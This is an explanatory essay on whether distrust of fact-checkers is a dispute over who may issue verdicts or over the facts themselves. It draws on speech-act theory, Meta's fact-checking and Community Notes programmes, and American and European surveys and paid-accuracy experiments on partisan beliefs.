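# Distrust of fact-checkers: a dispute over authority or over the facts?

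## What is the difference between disputing a fact and disputing who may declare it?

Fact-checkers are organisations or people that publish judgments, called verdicts, on whether public claims are true. Some, such as PolitiFact in the United States, grew out of newspapers, while others work inside news agencies such as Agence France-Presse (AFP). Many people distrust fact-checkers. They may think a verdict is wrong, or they may accept the verdict but object that this organisation, or perhaps any organisation, has no right to issue it.

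A factual dispute is about whether a claim is true, while an authority dispute is about who is entitled to rule publicly on whether it is true. People seldom say which kind of dispute they are having, and often they are having both. Most research on distrust of fact-checkers comes from the United States, so its findings may not apply to other countries.

### From a claim to a warning label

PolitiFact's process is fairly typical. Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, describes how staff search speeches, advertisements and Facebook posts for statements they can verify. They do not check opinions and, since they cannot check everything, choose the claims they find most newsworthy and significant. A writer researches the claim, lists the sources and recommends a rating on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". A panel of at least three editors then decides the rating. According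 to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*, two votes are enough, and the editors consider how they have handled similar statements before, which they call PolitiFact's "jurisprudence".

PolitiFact borrows terms from the courts, such as "rulings" and a "burden of proof" that falls on whoever made the claim. But Adair says it publishes its sources so that readers can judge for themselves whether they agree, which is a reason no court would give. If a mistake is serious, the panel meets again and may change the rating.

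Nothing further happens on PolitiFact's own website, but more can follow on a social network. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has paid fact-checkers to rate posts since 2016, and its *How fact-checking works* (2025) describes the process outside the United States. Software and users flag suspicious posts, and fact-checkers also find some themselves. When fact-checkers rate a post false or misleading, Meta attaches a warning label telling readers so, and it shows posts with the worse ratings to fewer people.

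Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end the American arm of this programme and replace it with Community Notes, a system in which users write the corrections. According to Meta's *Our approach to misinformation*, a note appears only when contributors who normally disagree with one another both find it helpful. In September 2026 Meta began testing the system in sixteen Latin American countries. Interia's *Nowy plan Mety wywołał oburzenie ekspertów. Użytkownicy ocenią, co jest prawdą* quotes the company as saying that, if it becomes confident in the product there, it will consider publishing notes and gradually winding down professional fact-checking. The change affects who may attach a correction to a post, but not whether the post is true. Somebody who objected only to the fact-checkers ought therefore to find it an improvement, while somebody who thinks the flagged posts are true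 ought to object to the notes as much as to the labels.

### What declaring adds to asserting

Philosophers of language have worked on this distinction for decades, mostly using courts and ball games as examples. They start with the speech act, which is something a person can do by meaning to do it in words, such as resigning by saying that you resign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* also counts promising and asserting as speech acts, but not convincing, because you cannot convince somebody merely by meaning to.

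In *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin uses "verdictives" for speech acts that deliver a finding, "official or unofficial", on a matter of fact or value that is hard to be certain about. His typical examples are the verdicts of juries and umpires, but estimates and appraisals also count, and a verdictive need not be final. When a cricket umpire gives a batsman out, the batsman is out because the umpire has the authority to decide. But the call is still correct or incorrect on the evidence, which is why it makes sense for the crowd to boo. Austin contrasts verdictives, such as "It is yours", with exercitives, such as "You shall have it", which decide that something is *to be* so.

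John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) uses the idea of direction of fit to address how one utterance can both report a state of affairs and create one. Searle borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe in which a detective follows a shopper around a supermarket and writes down everything the man takes. If the detective has written "bacon" and the man took pork chops, the detective corrects the list, because the list is supposed to fit the world. Assertions are also supposed to fit the world. A declaration such as "You're fired" makes the world fit the words, but only if the speaker holds the right position in an institution outside language, such as a company, church or state.

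Searle then noticed that "you are out" and "you are guilty" are both assertions and declarations. He called them representative declarations, and in a later reprint assertive declarations. Institutions need them because arguments about facts could otherwise go on forever, and someone has to decide whether to release the prisoner or lock him up. These declarations still make a claim about the facts, so Searle points out that a judge who says "guilty" can be lying, while a head of state who declares war cannot.

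This double character leads to a puzzle, which the legal theorist D. W. P. Ruiter raised in 1993. If the judge's words make the defendant guilty, then a judge who convicts an innocent man has apparently said something true. *Final But Not Infallible: Two Dimensions Of Judicial Decisions* (1998) answers the puzzle by distinguishing two discussions the judge takes part in. The judge's declaration settles the dispute between prosecution and defence, so the man is guilty in law until another court overturns the conviction. But in the discussion between the judge and anyone who doubts the judgment, "he is guilty" is an ordinary assertion, and in this case it is false.

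An example in the same paper matches these two disputes almost exactly. A judge finds a man guilty of murdering his wife. The man may reply that he acted in self-defence, and then the judge has to point to evidence that he intended to kill her. If he replies instead that the court has no jurisdiction, the judge has to point to evidence that the killing took place in London. Evidence that settles one reply doesn't answer the other, because the man could be guilty of murder even if the court has no jurisdiction to try him.

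The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the difference with a game in *The Concept of Law* (1961), which *Final But Not Infallible* quotes. During the game, the score is what the scorer says it is, since no player can overrule him. But the scorer has a duty to apply the scoring rule as well as he can, so his rulings are final but not infallible. If he could simply choose the score, Hart argued, it would be a different game, which he called "scorer's discretion". *Hart on Judicial Discretion* notes that Hart did leave judges a limited amount of discretion where the law has gaps. PolitiFact's editors presumably have some too when they are deciding between "Half True" and "Mostly False".

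A fact-checker's verdict on PolitiFact's website looks like a verdictive of Austin's unofficial sort. Nobody loses an office or a point because of it, and anybody else may publish the opposite. Within Meta's programme, the same verdict from the same editors also had declarative force. A post rated "False" counted as false for the purposes of the Facebook feed, much as a batsman given out by the umpire counts as out, unless its author won an appeal of the kind PolitiFact described in January 2025. In April 2025 Meta said it would stop demoting fact-checked posts for users in the United States, except for certain hoaxes. American verdicts lost most of their declarative force on Meta's platforms, although the evidence behind them had not changed.

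A reader who rejects a fact-checker's standing therefore weakens the verdict's authority without affecting its truth. In *The Austinian Conception of Illocution*, Sbisà (2014) reads Austin as holding that the conventional effects of speech acts are defeasible and depend on agreement between people. A court can still use bailiffs to enforce its ruling against a defendant who refuses to recognise its authority. A fact-checker relies on its readers' acceptance and perhaps a contract with a platform. Where those fail, its verdict no longer settles the question for anyone and becomes one more assertion to be weighed on its evidence.

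### Four readers of one post

In early January 2025, a post on Threads said "22 states will not be certifying the election", and PolitiFact rated the claim "False". Suppose four people see the post with a warning label. A pollster later asks each of them, "Is the claim true?" and "Are fact-checkers fair?"

| | Accepts the fact-checker's standing | Rejects the fact-checker's standing |
|---|---|---|
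| **Accepts the verdict** | **Ruth.** Is the claim true? "No." Are fact-checkers fair? "Yes." | **Omar.** Is the claim true? "No." Are fact-checkers fair? "No, and nobody appointed them." |
| **Rejects the verdict** | **Lena.** Is the claim true? "Yes, they slipped up on this one." Are fact-checkers fair? "Generally, yes." | **Carl.** Is the claim true? "Yes." Are fact-checkers fair? "No." |

Omar disputes only PolitiFact's authority. He may have followed the certifications in the news and found the post as silly as PolitiFact did. Lena disputes the facts. She thinks PolitiFact got this ruling wrong, but she still wants fact-checkers to make rulings. Carl disputes both the ruling and PolitiFact's authority to make it.

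If the pollster asks only about fairness, Omar and Carl give the same answer and will be counted together in a headline about distrust of fact-checkers, even though Omar agrees with Ruth about what happened in the election and Carl does not. If the pollster asks only about the claim, Omar and Ruth give the same answer, which hides their disagreement about fairness. To tell the four apart, a researcher has to ask each person both questions, preferably about the same claim.

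Even then, the fairness question is a rough measure. Someone might think fact-checkers scrupulously fair and still deny that Meta should have let anyone rule on other people's posts, or think them a bit biased and still accept that the job needs doing. Answers about fairness can also depend on disputes over facts. A reader who says that fact-checkers call "false" whatever they dislike is accusing them, in Hart's terms, of playing scorer's discretion. If asked for proof, he will probably list verdicts he thinks were wrong, and his dispute over authority will then depend on factual ones. Omar's objection that "nobody appointed them" needs no such list, because it would stand even if every verdict were right.

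### Complaints about selection, severity and penalties

A good deal of the criticism of fact-checkers fits neither dispute very well, although people tend to voice it in the same breath.

Part of the dispute is about which claims get checked. A fact-checker could examine ten statements by one party's politicians for every one by the other's, judge all eleven correctly, and still leave readers with a lopsided picture of who tells the truth. Selection is partly a matter of taste, and a PolitiFact journalist told the American Press Institute that the staff check some claims simply because they sound interesting. Community Notes has begun to show that selection also depends on who does the checking. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found a note on only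 3.0% of them, against 20.5% on X, which runs a similar system. Meta replied that its notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as the old American programme labelled, and that the system is still young. The low percentage and Meta's claim can both be true if users are writing notes about other matters. However, a post may lack a note either because nobody wrote one or because contributors who normally disagree did not agree on it, and the 3.0% figure does not separate the two.

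People can also dispute how severe a rating should be. In 2012 Harry Reid, who led the Democrats in the US Senate, said that somebody had told him that Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president, had paid no taxes for ten years. Nieman Lab reported that PolitiFact gave this its harshest rating, "Pants on Fire", although nobody outside could know what Romney had paid. Reid offered no evidence, so the burden-of-proof rule explains a harsh rating. But by PolitiFact's definitions, a claim rated "Pants on Fire" rather than "False" must also be ridiculous. A reader could agree with PolitiFact about everything that was known of Romney's taxes, respect its right to rate the claim, and still think the label too harsh. In the middle of the scale, a complaint about severity is partly a factual dispute, because choosing between "Half True" and "Mostly False" means deciding how much the missing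 details matter.

The angriest complaints concern the penalty. In Austin's terms, Meta's programme gives verdictives and exercitives to different bodies, since the fact-checker finds that a post is false and Meta decides what happens to it. Under Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* (2025), an account outside the United States that repeatedly posts "False" or "Altered" material has all its posts pushed down the feed for 90 days, and pages can lose the ability to earn money. Meta does not delete a post just because of a fact-check, and its *Fact-Checked Misinformation* says that the company generally labels "Missing Context" posts without limiting their distribution. la diaria's *LatamChequea pide a Meta que no reemplace la verificación independiente* carries Latin American fact-checkers' response to the September 2026 test, in which they relied on this division of labour, saying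 that they rate posts and the platform then chooses the measures. That is accurate but slightly self-serving, since fact-checkers in the programme know roughly what a "False" rating will trigger.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made nearly all of these objections at once when he ended the American programme. Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* (2026) quotes him as calling fact-checkers "too politically biased", which questions whether they are fit to judge, and notes that he gave no evidence. An AFP report published by Boursorama, *Meta teste les notes des internautes en Amérique latine* (2026), says he also complained of too many errors and too much censorship. Whether fact-checkers made errors is a question of fact that could be checked verdict by verdict. Meta itself was responsible for what he called censorship.

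The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because, if partisans dispute the facts themselves, honesty is a more contested aim for an AI than it can seem. It can look like an aim that people with opposed values could all accept.

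## What do surveys of trust in fact-checkers measure?

Claims that Republicans distrust fact-checkers often rely on a single survey question from 2019. Pew, an American polling organisation, asked whether fact-checking efforts by news outlets and other organisations tend to "deal fairly with all sides" or to "favor one side". Walker and Gottfried (2019), in *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor*, report that 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats chose "favor one side". The public as a whole was almost evenly split.

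Respondents did not have to say whether any claim was true, so the 70% can include both people like Omar, who accept the fact-checkers' verdicts, and people like Carl, who reject them.

When Pew asked a similar question about news organisations, 89% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats saw favouritism. Both parties therefore thought better of fact-checkers than of the press, Republicans by 19 points and Democrats by 28. Many Americans know fact-checking as something newspapers and broadcasters do, so part of the 70% probably reflects a dislike of the press that has little to do with any verdict. Republicans' distrust doesn't seem to come from a belief that ordinary people could do the job better, since only 25% of them were very confident that they could check the accuracy of a news story themselves, compared with 34% of Democrats.

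These figures are now seven years old, and Pew does not appear to have repeated the question. A later Pew survey again asked people how confident they were about checking a story themselves, but that is a different question. The nearest newer substitute is YouGov's *Social Media and Free Speech*, a poll of 1,156 American adults in the days after Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme in January 2025. In it, 37% called "political bias among fact-checkers" a very serious problem on social media, and another 25% somewhat serious. But YouGov listed bias with other problems such as harassment, and so assumed that some bias existed. Only 8% of respondents wanted social media companies to take no action against false posts, and 16% were unsure. Most of those who worry about biased fact-checkers must therefore still want somebody to act on false posts, and whoever does so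 would have to decide which posts are false.

### A score from eight questions

A single question is a crude measure of trust in fact-checkers. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) uses a better one, a score that combines the answers to eight questions, including how often people think they can "trust professional fact-checkers to check the news fairly". Martel and Rand tested the score on 1,000 social media users. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's summary of the research, *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), describes the score as highly reliable and reports that it predicted which participants would choose to see warning labels in a later task. The score is therefore linked to behavior as well as opinion, since people with low scores tend to decline the labels when given the choice.

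The researchers also placed each participant on a six-point scale from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican. Trust was lower towards the Republican end, as Pew's result would suggest. Surprisingly, the gap between the parties was wider among people who scored higher on analytic thinking and among people with more procedural news knowledge, which roughly means knowing how the news gets made. Martel reports this in *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, the thesis behind the published paper.

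This finding weakens the popular explanation that Republicans distrust fact-checkers because they don't understand journalism or haven't stopped to think. If that were the reason, the gap should be smaller among people who understand journalism and stop to think. The finding doesn't rule the explanation out, because someone can know how a newsroom works without ever having read a fact-check. But a leaflet about how fact-checkers work would be unlikely to close the gap.

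The finding still leaves most explanations open. A Republican who follows the news closely has had more chances to see verdicts he thinks are wrong, in which case his distrust would come from many small factual disputes. He has also had more chances to hear Republican politicians attack fact-checkers, and he may have noticed which politicians the fact-checkers choose to check. Any of these would lower his score. The gap between the parties would also widen if knowledgeable Democrats trusted fact-checkers more and Republicans' trust stayed the same.

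A low trust score doesn't show what somebody thinks of fact-checkers' competence. Martel and Rand suggest, as one explanation for the results of their later experiments with warning labels, that some people with low scores may trust fact-checkers' skills but distrust how they choose headlines. Another suggestion is that some low scores express party loyalty more than belief. A single score can't distinguish these people from those who think the verdicts are false.

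### Approving of the job and doubting the work

A European survey from the same month as Pew's comes closer to separating the two disputes, because it measured views of accuracy and bias separately. For *How Politics Shape Views Toward Fact-Checking*, Lyons, Merola and colleagues (2020) surveyed 6,067 people in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. They asked how favourably respondents viewed fact-checking and whether they wanted more or less of it. They also asked two yes-or-no questions: whether fact-checkers "get facts straight" and whether they are unbiased on political and social issues.

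Most people approved of fact-checking and generally wanted more of it, but most did not believe that fact-checkers were unbiased or got the facts straight. These views are compatible, just as many people think the police should exist but that their local force is very bad at its job. A question about "trust" would not distinguish doubts about fact-checkers' work from doubts about whether anyone should be doing it.

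The answers about accuracy and bias had a correlation of 0.46, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. So people who thought fact-checkers biased also tended to think them inaccurate, but many must have accused them of only one of these faults. The correlation between thinking fact-checkers unbiased and wanting more fact-checking was only 0.12. Lyons and colleagues nonetheless averaged all the attitudes into one favourability scale. They had some justification, since a statistical test found a single factor behind the answers, but the scale's internal consistency was a modest 0.62. The separate items are more informative here than the average.

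In Europe, attitudes to fact-checkers also varied with conservatism and with discontent at the established order. Conservatives viewed fact-checking less favourably in Sweden, Germany and Spain. On a favourability scale from 0 to 1, a German at the conservative end of the ten-point political scale would score about 0.19 lower than an otherwise similar German at the other end. Conservatism made no clear difference in France, Italy and Poland. Discontent predicted dislike more consistently. People who were dissatisfied with democracy viewed fact-checkers less favourably in every country but Poland, and people who disliked the European Union did so in every country but France. Distrust of fact-checkers in the United States may therefore be found mainly in one party partly because the country has only two.

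Political views hardly predicted whether people wanted more fact-checking, so Europeans on the right, and those who disliked the EU, seem to have objected to how fact-checkers do the job rather than to the whole idea of public fact-checking. They may, however, have wanted more fact-checking of the other side. Most respondents were not very familiar with fact-checking, and Lyons and colleagues allow that respondents' views may be shallow. The political divides were about as large among people who knew fact-checking well as among people who didn't, which suggests to Lyons and colleagues that people were applying a general attitude to the media. This is somewhat at odds with the American finding that knowledge widens the gap, but both results could be right, because the European measure is how familiar people say they are with fact-checking and the American one is about news skills.

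### Who may check whom

Some surveys ask directly whether an organization should fact-check. For *Does the public support fact-checking social media?*, Rich, Milden and Wagner (2020) recruited 1,027 Americans through Amazon's crowdsourcing site in July 2020 and randomly gave each person one of two statements. One was "Social media companies should provide fact checks of statements from politicians." The other replaced "politicians" with "President Trump".

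Among Republicans, 57% agreed with the statement about politicians and 42% agreed with the one about Trump. Among Democrats, the figures were 87% and 86%. Because respondents were randomly assigned a statement, the two groups of Republicans should have had similar views on fact-checking in principle, so the 15-point gap comes from naming Trump. Rich and colleagues suggest that Republicans may have thought it unfair to single him out. They may also have expected him to do badly. Either way, a sizeable minority of Republicans seem to accept platforms fact-checking politicians only when Trump isn't named. The experiment can't show whether Democrats would respond the same way, because no version named Joe Biden. The sample was also better educated than the country as a whole.

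In the same survey, among Republicans who saw the Trump version, 60% of those worried about catching COVID-19 supported fact-checks, compared with 18% of those who weren't worried. Worry about a virus depends partly on how dangerous a person thinks it is, and Trump and his fact-checkers disagreed about the danger. So people's answers about who may check the president could depend on what they already believed about the facts. This is only a correlation, and worried Republicans may have differed from the others in many ways, but it is a reason not to treat any question about permission as a pure measure of a dispute over authority.

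In more recent polls, many Americans accept a role for fact-checkers in judging posts. Martel and Rand polled nearly 1,000 Americans just after Meta's announcement and published the results in *We need content moderation* (2025), an opinion article in The Hill arguing that Meta had misjudged the public. They found that 63% of Republicans supported "false information" labels on posts that independent fact-checkers had judged false. When asked who should decide for platforms whether posts are false, 39% of respondents chose fact-checkers alone, 40% chose fact-checkers and users together, and 8% chose users alone. Even among Republicans, only 11% chose users alone. Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info by social media* reports that 63% of adults find it acceptable for independent fact-checking organisations to verify posts about public health.

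Pew found that 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favour one side, yet in the later poll 63% wanted platforms to label posts on fact-checkers' word. If a single group of Republicans had given both sets of answers, at least a third of them would have held both views. The polls were six years apart, and the wording of the later one is generous to fact-checkers, since it calls them independent and says the labels would link to "verifiably correct information". Some overlap is still likely, though the two attitudes are related. In *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness*, King, Phillips and Carley (2025) asked 1,010 American social media users about ten ways of countering misinformation and found that people's support depended partly on how fair they thought each one was.

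### Federal agencies under new management

PolitiFact's ownership doesn't change with elections, so it is hard to test whether people would trust the same verdicts from a different source. Control of US federal agencies does change, and in January 2025 it passed from a Democratic president to a Republican one. *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, surveyed 1,036 adults in July and August 2026. It found that between 2024 and 2026, trust in information about the government from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats.

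These people had "at least a moderate amount" of trust in the agencies, as the AP-NORC press release says. The summary at the front of the report wrongly says they trusted the agencies "a great deal" or "quite a bit". The report's own chart shows that in 2026 only 9% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats had that much trust, and that the rest of the 49% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats picked "a moderate amount". USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026), from the organisation that funded the poll, gives a consistent figure of 11% for all adults at the higher level. Strong trust among Republicans rose only from 8% to 9%, so they have moved from distrust to something like tolerance. Among Democrats, strong trust fell from 30% to 12%.

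Trust may depend on who controls the agency. Republicans' trust fits this pattern, at 48% in 2020 under Trump, 26% in 2024 under Biden and 49% in 2026 under Trump again. Trust among independents, who had no party to win or lose the White House, rose only from 37% to 41% between 2024 and 2026. Over the same two years, the share of Republicans who said that the president's political beliefs heavily influence government information rose from 45% to 55%, so it is very unlikely that they came to trust the agencies because they thought them more neutral. When asked about their own reasoning, only 12% of adults said they would be very likely to consider information factual because it came from someone they agree with politically, although another 50% said moderately likely.

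The other reading is that the information itself changed, and there is reason to think it did. Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders (2026), in *Six in 10 Americans don’t trust what the federal government tells them*, note that thousands of federal employees have left since Trump returned, that experts have warned about the quality of the data, and that the administration's new vaccine advice has put it at odds with medical organisations. Democrats' answers support this reading better than Republicans' do. In September 2020, also under Trump, 56% of Democrats trusted the agencies at least moderately, and in 2026 only 41% did. If trust depended only on who was in power, those numbers should be about the same, and sampling error would not easily explain a 15-point difference. Even with Trump in office, about six in ten Republicans have little or no trust in federal information on vaccines, much the same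 as Democrats.

Both rounds of a poll by SSRS, an American survey company, took place under the same president, in June 2025 and March 2026. The share of adults who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 53% to 47% between them, so a change in which party holds the presidency can't explain the decline. It might reflect worse statistics or just more months of bad news about the government, since very few respondents will have checked the figures themselves. Control of the presidency seems to explain most of the change in trust among Republicans but only part of the change among Democrats.

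The SSRS results also show people judging an authority separately from its facts. In March 2026, 69% of Democrats had very little or no confidence in the federal government, compared with 32% of Republicans. Yet 50% of Democrats tended to trust federal statistics, about the same as the 53% of Republicans, and 49% of Democrats agreed that the statistics are generally accurate, compared with 44% of Republicans. Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders interviewed someone with the reverse combination, Jeremy Cove, a Republican from Missouri. He voted for Trump and trusts his administration on vaccines, but disagrees with it about whether humans are contributing to climate change. His position is similar to that of Lena, who wants fact-checkers to issue rulings but thinks one of them was wrong.

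### What each wording can detect

In a 2026 AP-NORC poll, 43% of Americans said that political division comes more from relying on different facts, and 54% said it comes more from different beliefs about how to address the country's problems. The question had no option for people who think the division comes from disagreement over who gets to settle the facts.

The table groups the main survey questions by the kind of dispute they can detect. Even the accuracy questions ask respondents to judge fact-checkers' work as a whole, and none asks whether a particular claim is true.

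| Question | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Walker and Gottfried: do fact-checking efforts "deal fairly with all sides" or "favor one side"? | Authority dispute, roughly. It catches doubts about fitness to judge, whatever caused them. |
| Martel and Rand: eight questions on trust in professional fact-checkers | Authority dispute, roughly, for the same reason |
| YouGov: how serious a problem is "political bias among fact-checkers"? | Neither. The wording assumes the bias. |
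| Lyons and colleagues: are fact-checkers unbiased? | Authority dispute, roughly |
| Lyons and colleagues: do fact-checkers "get facts straight"? | Factual dispute, but only about their record in general |
| Lyons and colleagues: more fact-checking, or less? | Authority dispute, over whether the job needs doing |
| Rich and colleagues: should social media companies fact-check politicians, or President Trump? | Authority dispute, over the companies' role and whom they check |
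| The Hill: who should decide whether posts are false? | Authority dispute |
| AP-NORC: how much do you trust information from federal agencies? | Neither. Distrust of the agency and disbelief in its figures give the same answer. |
| SSRS: are federal statistics generally accurate? | Factual dispute, but only about the statistics in general |

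## How far apart are the parties on claims when no fact-checker is named?

The most direct test for a factual dispute is to show people a claim and ask whether it is true, without mentioning fact-checkers. Someone who dislikes fact-checkers can then object only to the claim. If Republicans and Democrats still answer differently, they disagree about the facts, or at least say they do.

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this kind in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, though their main question was whether ordinary people could do some of the fact-checkers' work. They used 207 of the articles Facebook gave them, which its software had selected, favouring those that were likely to be false, widely shared, or about health or civic matters. In February 2020 they recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Each person read the headline and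 opening lines of 20 articles and, without seeing a verdict, rated their accuracy on seven scales, which the researchers averaged. Separately, three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles, spending up to half an hour on each.

The three professionals agreed only moderately with one another. Their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, which fell to 0.56 on political articles. Asked to choose between "true", "misleading", "false" and "can't tell", all three made the same choice for 49% of the articles, and at least two did for 91%. Allen and colleagues discussed the disagreements with them in a trial round and found that they came from real differences of judgement, not carelessness. Other comparisons found similar levels of agreement. Four journalists who rated the same articles had an average correlation of 0.67, and an earlier comparison of PolitiFact with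 FactCheck.org, another American fact-checker, found 0.66. Since careful people who have researched the claims still disagree about a fair number of them, we should not expect a Democrat and a Republican who have read only the headline to agree more often.

The researchers then averaged the ratings of small groups balanced between the parties. When raters could see which website had published an article, a group of eight agreed with the fact-checkers' average rating about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.62). A group of 22 did slightly better, at 0.66. This comparison slightly overstates the crowd's performance, because an average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than one fact-checker's ratings. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with each of the others at 0.62 would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average. The crowd still did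 well, given that raters spent about 36 seconds on each article.

The average rating from a group balanced between Republicans and Democrats can match the fact-checkers' even when the two parties are far apart, because their leanings cancel out. A correlation also stays the same if one party rates every article a point lower than the other. *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, a review by Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023), is similarly favourable to crowds, but an accurate average is not evidence that Republicans and Democrats agree about the facts.

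Groups of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than groups of Republicans did, even on articles that had nothing to do with politics. The Republicans' distrust of fact-checkers in Pew's poll can't have caused this directly, since there were no verdicts to distrust. But groups of Democrats did not agree with the fact-checkers significantly more than balanced groups did, which would be surprising if Republicans saw most of the articles the opposite way. Allen and colleagues advise caution about the party results because their sample did not represent the country; about two-thirds of the raters had a degree.

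In both parties, people who knew more about politics or scored higher on a test of analytic thinking agreed more with the fact-checkers. But Martel found that the party gap in *trust* was wider among analytic thinkers and people who knew how the news gets made. A well-informed Republican may therefore agree with fact-checkers' verdicts more than other Republicans do without trusting fact-checkers any more, much like Omar, who accepts the verdict but rejects PolitiFact's standing. This is only a guess, since the two studies used different people and different tests of knowledge.

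Questions with a right answer measure the size of the gap better than ratings do. Peterson and Iyengar (2022), in *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, put such questions to 1,447 Democrats and Republicans in July 2020. The share of correct answers differed between the parties by an average of 29 percentage points on five questions about COVID-19, and by 32 points on contested subjects such as climate change, immigrant crime and voter fraud. The gap varied by question. Large majorities in both parties knew that older people accounted for a disproportionate number of COVID-19 deaths, and Republicans did better than Democrats on whether several Western European countries had more deaths per head than the United States. Peterson and Iyengar chose most of their subjects because the parties disputed them, so a gap of about 30 points is typical of contested facts and probably not of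 facts in general.

### Paying people to be right

A gap of 30 points would matter less if many people didn't believe their own answers. People lose nothing by giving a wrong answer in a survey, and a Republican who knows that unemployment fell under a Democratic president may still say that it rose. Political scientists call this expressive responding, or answering to show party loyalty rather than to say what one believes.

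To measure how much of the gap between the parties reflects what people believe, researchers pay a random part of the sample for correct answers. Payment gives people no new information, so if the gap shrinks, some of the unpaid answers weren't people's best judgement. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tried this in two national surveys in 2004 and 2008, while the Republican George W. Bush was president. They asked about topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of petrol, and set a time limit to stop people looking up the answers. Then they counted how often people's mistakes favoured their own party and how often they favoured the other one.

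Without payment, 39.6% of answers were mistakes in favour of the respondent's party and 28.1% were mistakes against it, a bias of 11.5 points. With a payment of one or two dollars for each correct answer, the bias fell by nearly half, to 6.1 points.

In 2008 Prior and colleagues also showed one unpaid group a message in red saying it was "really important" to answer as accurately as possible. That group's bias was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 in the paid group and 9.9 in the group that got neither money nor message. If a request reduces bias as much as paying two dollars, many of the biased answers can't have come from deep conviction.

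Among people who got neither money nor encouragement, those who knew most about politics were the most biased. With either incentive, they were no more biased than anyone else. Prior and colleagues conclude that well-informed partisans often know the facts that are awkward for their party but feel a stronger urge than others to give the loyal answer. Some of the bias may also have come from laziness. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate might assume it is high because a Republican is in office, and an incentive may make her think again.

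Bullock, Gerber and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2008 and 2012, reported in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). Paying people for correct answers closed slightly more than half of the gap between the parties, according to Prior and colleagues' comparison of the two papers. Also paying some people for answering "don't know" closed it further. If a correct answer earns a dollar and "don't know" earns 40 cents, someone who thinks they have less than a 40% chance of being right can expect to earn more by answering "don't know". People often did so, and Bullock and colleagues conclude that the apparent gulf between the parties "may be more illusory than real".

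An invented example shows how the two payments divide up the gap between the parties. Suppose unemployment fell last year under a Democratic president. A pollster asks three similar samples, each of 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats, whether it rose or fell, and pays each sample differently.

| Payment (invented figures) | Republicans who say it rose | Democrats who say it rose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
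| None | 60 | 20 | 40 points |
| For correct answers | 44 | 20 | 24 points |
| For correct answers and for "don't know" | 32 | 16 | 16 points |

Paying for correct answers removes 16 points of the gap. This part is expressive, because 16 Republicans knew that unemployment had fallen and hadn't wanted to say so. Paying for "don't know" removes another 8 points, which come from ignorance. Twelve Republicans and 4 Democrats had been guessing, and the Republicans were more inclined to guess that things had got worse. The last 16 points come from people who stick to their answer when it costs them money, and they seem to be sincere. A newspaper with only the unpaid survey would report a 40-point difference in belief, more than twice the sincere difference.

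### Beliefs that payment barely moves

Later experiments found that paying for correct answers had much smaller effects. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, asked about facts that politicians were disputing at the time. One statement, Dolan (2020) reports in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, was that people had cast millions of illegal votes in the 2016 presidential election. The 2,700 participants picked one of five articles on each topic to read, then said whether the statement was true or false. Offering 50 cents for each correct answer reduced the gap between the parties only slightly.

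The money made no difference to which articles people chose. Somebody who read a partisan website for fun but didn't believe it would presumably have picked another source once there was money at stake. Many people must therefore think their own side's outlets are at least as accurate as the others. For them, the disagreement may start with which sources they trust.

The reward may have been too small, as the Polarization Research Lab notes in its summary of the experiment. Peterson and Iyengar's 2020 survey is some evidence against this, because quadrupling the reward did little. It offered some people 25 cents per correct answer and others a dollar. On COVID-19, the share of correct answers rose by 1 point for 25 cents, which could be chance, and by 3 points for a dollar. On the other subjects, it rose by 5 points for 25 cents and by 4 for a dollar. A thousand dollars might do more, but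 no survey could afford to offer that much.

These small rises slightly understate how much payment could have narrowed the gap, because they are averages over both parties. If the parties were equal in size and all of the improvement came from whichever party found the truth awkward, that party's score would have risen by about twice as much. That would take about 6 points off the 29-point gap on COVID-19 and about 10 points off the 32-point gap on the other subjects, leaving more than two-thirds of each gap.

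It isn't clear why payment had a much larger effect in the earlier experiments. Prior and colleagues asked about economic statistics, which people can know without caring much about them, while Peterson and Iyengar asked about facts central to political arguments. Peterson and Iyengar's participants also read an article before answering, and the partisan articles sometimes left out the relevant fact, so their readers might sincerely give a wrong answer. The surveys were also more than a decade apart, and partisans may have come to believe more of what they say.

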